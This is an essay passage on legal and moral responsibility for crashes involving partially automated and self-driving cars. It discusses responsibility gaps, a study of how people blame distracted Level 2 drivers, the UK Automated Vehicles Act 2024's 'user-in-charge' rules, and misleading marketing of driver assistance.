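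Smith points to a model law by the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for American states to adopt. Under this law, an "automated driving provider" identifies itself to the state and declares that the vehicle can obey the traffic code. The provider then counts as the legal driver from when automated operation begins until a human intentionally ends it. Smith prefers this to schemes that give the person inside an intermediate role. He thinks a person is either intentionally driving or not driving, because sharing responsibility among everyone leaves no one responsible.

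The rule suits a driverless taxi very well, because the company then makes the kind of commitment that justifies trust on Katherine Hawley's account. It fits Level 2 awkwardly, because the supervisor, not the company, is legally the driver even while the company's software does all the steering. Most of the promise would still bind a Level 2 maker, though. It can market only what it believes to be safe in the hands of real customers, and it can publish its failures.

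Others think that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 out of concern about machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's designer or operator responsible for its errors, but if it keeps learning from experience, they may be unable to predict what it will do. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the choice he posed as one between using such machines, accepting that no one will be responsible for some of what they do, and giving them up along with their benefits. Several philosophers deny that such gaps exist or matter. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* names Daniel Tigard, who holds that there is no gap once we clarify the concepts, and Christian List, who thinks that an AI system might itself bear responsibility, as organisations do.

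The dispute is easier to settle if we ask what kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish gaps in culpability, where nobody deserves blame, from gaps in accountability, where nobody can explain what happened. There can also be a gap in active responsibility, where the people who ought to prevent harm can't or don't. A legislature can ensure that someone compensates the injured man, but that doesn't make anyone blameworthy or ensure that anyone is watching for the van.

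At Level 2 there is rarely any doubt about who will be held responsible, since the driver is responsible under both the manual and the law, and the public usually blames her too. A responsibility gap arises if she didn't deserve the blame and nobody else accepts it.

### Blame for a task people do badly

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested how readily people blame the driver. They gave 250 participants one of five short stories. In each, a partially automated car had driven well for a long time, then encountered a situation it couldn't handle and prompted the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to take over and the car crashed. In one story the driver had been paying full attention. In the other four she had been choosing a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming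 about a holiday.

Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to avoid the crash. They rated the distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points lower than the attentive driver's on a 100-point scale. But this had no measurable effect on how they assigned responsibility. They gave the car about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and its maker about 56 points less. They also held a driver whose mind had wandered about as responsible as one who had chosen to use the screen.

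These judgements may be less harsh than they appear. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, covering legal, causal and moral responsibility and the duties of a role. Someone who gave the daydreaming driver 80 points may have meant only that watching was her job. Participants may also have reasoned that a driver who starts reading the news has made herself unable to respond, as a drunk driver has. That would justify blaming the driver who read the news, but it doesn't explain why participants held the daydreaming driver no less responsible.

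Whether the blame is fair depends on what the driver could reasonably have done, which differs among three drivers who all failed to supervise.

One driver was playing a game on her phone. People find it hard to watch a road for an hour when nothing happens, but she could easily have avoided this failure by leaving her phone in a bag. It is therefore fair to blame her, even if the car's design made the game more tempting.

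Another driver had her phone in her bag and her eyes on the road, but after 40 quiet minutes she was thinking about something else. She didn't decide to do this, and there may have been no moment when she could have prevented it. One could trace her failure to her decision to switch the system on and leave it on, but she was using the car on a long motorway journey, which is what the maker sold it for. By comparison, a night watchman who falls asleep after an hour on duty is at fault, but if his employer has kept him on duty for 30 hours, most of the fault is the employer's, even though he signed a contract to stay awake.

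The third driver saw the van and expected the car to brake, as did many of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track. More than a quarter of the drivers in that test failed, though they were willing and had been warned, which is better evidence about the task than about their characters. Blaming the driver is least fair in this case, because she did most of what the company asked of her, and the company could have learned from such tests how often that wouldn't be enough.

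It can still be fair to hold the second and third drivers liable, even if they are not to blame. The injured man needs compensation, a driver who benefits from a dangerous machine can reasonably be expected to insure it, and insurance spreads the cost. Punishment is harder to justify because it implies that the driver deserved it. There is also a practical reason to separate liability from punishment. The threat of punishment may persuade people to put their phones away, but it can't lengthen their attention spans, whereas a maker that shares the cost of predictable lapses has a reason to design cars that allow for them.

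Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proposal along these lines by Rachum-Twaig and Perl to create a legal role of "supervisor" for people in semi-autonomous cars. A supervisor's liability would depend on whether the car had given her adequate alerts and information about the road and its own state. This would protect a driver whose car failed without warning. But a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch for such failures, so courts would have to decide which ones a person could have caught.

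### The rules at the end of 2026

British law will give the person in the driver's seat the intermediate role that Walker Smith would rather avoid. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she is the "user-in-charge" if the government has authorised the car's self-driving feature for this kind of use, the feature is on, and she is in a position to control the car but isn't doing so. She is then not guilty of any offence that arises from how the car drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that primary responsibility for such offences passes to the company behind the authorisation, such as the manufacturer. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

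The immunity ends if the car has asked her to take over and her time to respond has run out, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation. She is still responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if she chooses to leave it there. She also loses the immunity if she has tampered with the car to make the feature work where it shouldn't. The immunity covers only the manner of driving, not the driver's condition or qualifications, so it doesn't excuse being drunk or unlicensed.

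The Act can protect a user-in-charge who takes over just before a crash. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry and she seizes the wheel too late, she is no longer the user-in-charge, but she remains immune if the offence results from what the car did and if, after taking over, she drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances. The Act therefore takes account of her ability, which Beckers's participants did not. However, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no request to take over had expired, and she will probably need the car's records to do so.

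None of this protects a Level 2 driver, who is still the driver in every respect. If she climbs into the back seat while the car is moving, she commits a new offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment if someone dies.

Most of these rules aren't in force yet. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation of self-driving cars, in the second half of 2027. Nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government has authorised a car. A consultation closed in September 2026 on ten draft safety principles, which are meant to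 make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Two United Nations regulations, which many countries use to approve new vehicles, divide the duties at about the same point. Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for Level 2, and leaves the driver responsible for controlling and monitoring the car throughout. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. Both are technical standards, so national law determines who pays or faces charges after a crash. SHMA's *UK government’s call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* mentions further UN work on rules for automated driving systems in general.

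A company that sells a Level 3 car can go beyond what the law requires and promise to accept liability while the system is driving. That promise can decide who pays a person injured in a crash, but it can't protect the driver from prosecution, because a company can't change who commits an offence. That protection requires a statute like the British one, or like the American model law in a state that has adopted it.

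Regulators have also begun to restrict what companies may call their systems, as in California's ruling against Tesla's product names and China's planned standard. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* notes that the British government has asked for evidence on restricting misleading claims about automation. Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "autonowashing" for presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is. They also quote guidance for NHTSA that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver. She then depends on the name and the instructions to learn whether she must watch the road. A company that has used the name to suggest she need not has a weak case if it argues after a crash that she knew what she was agreeing to.
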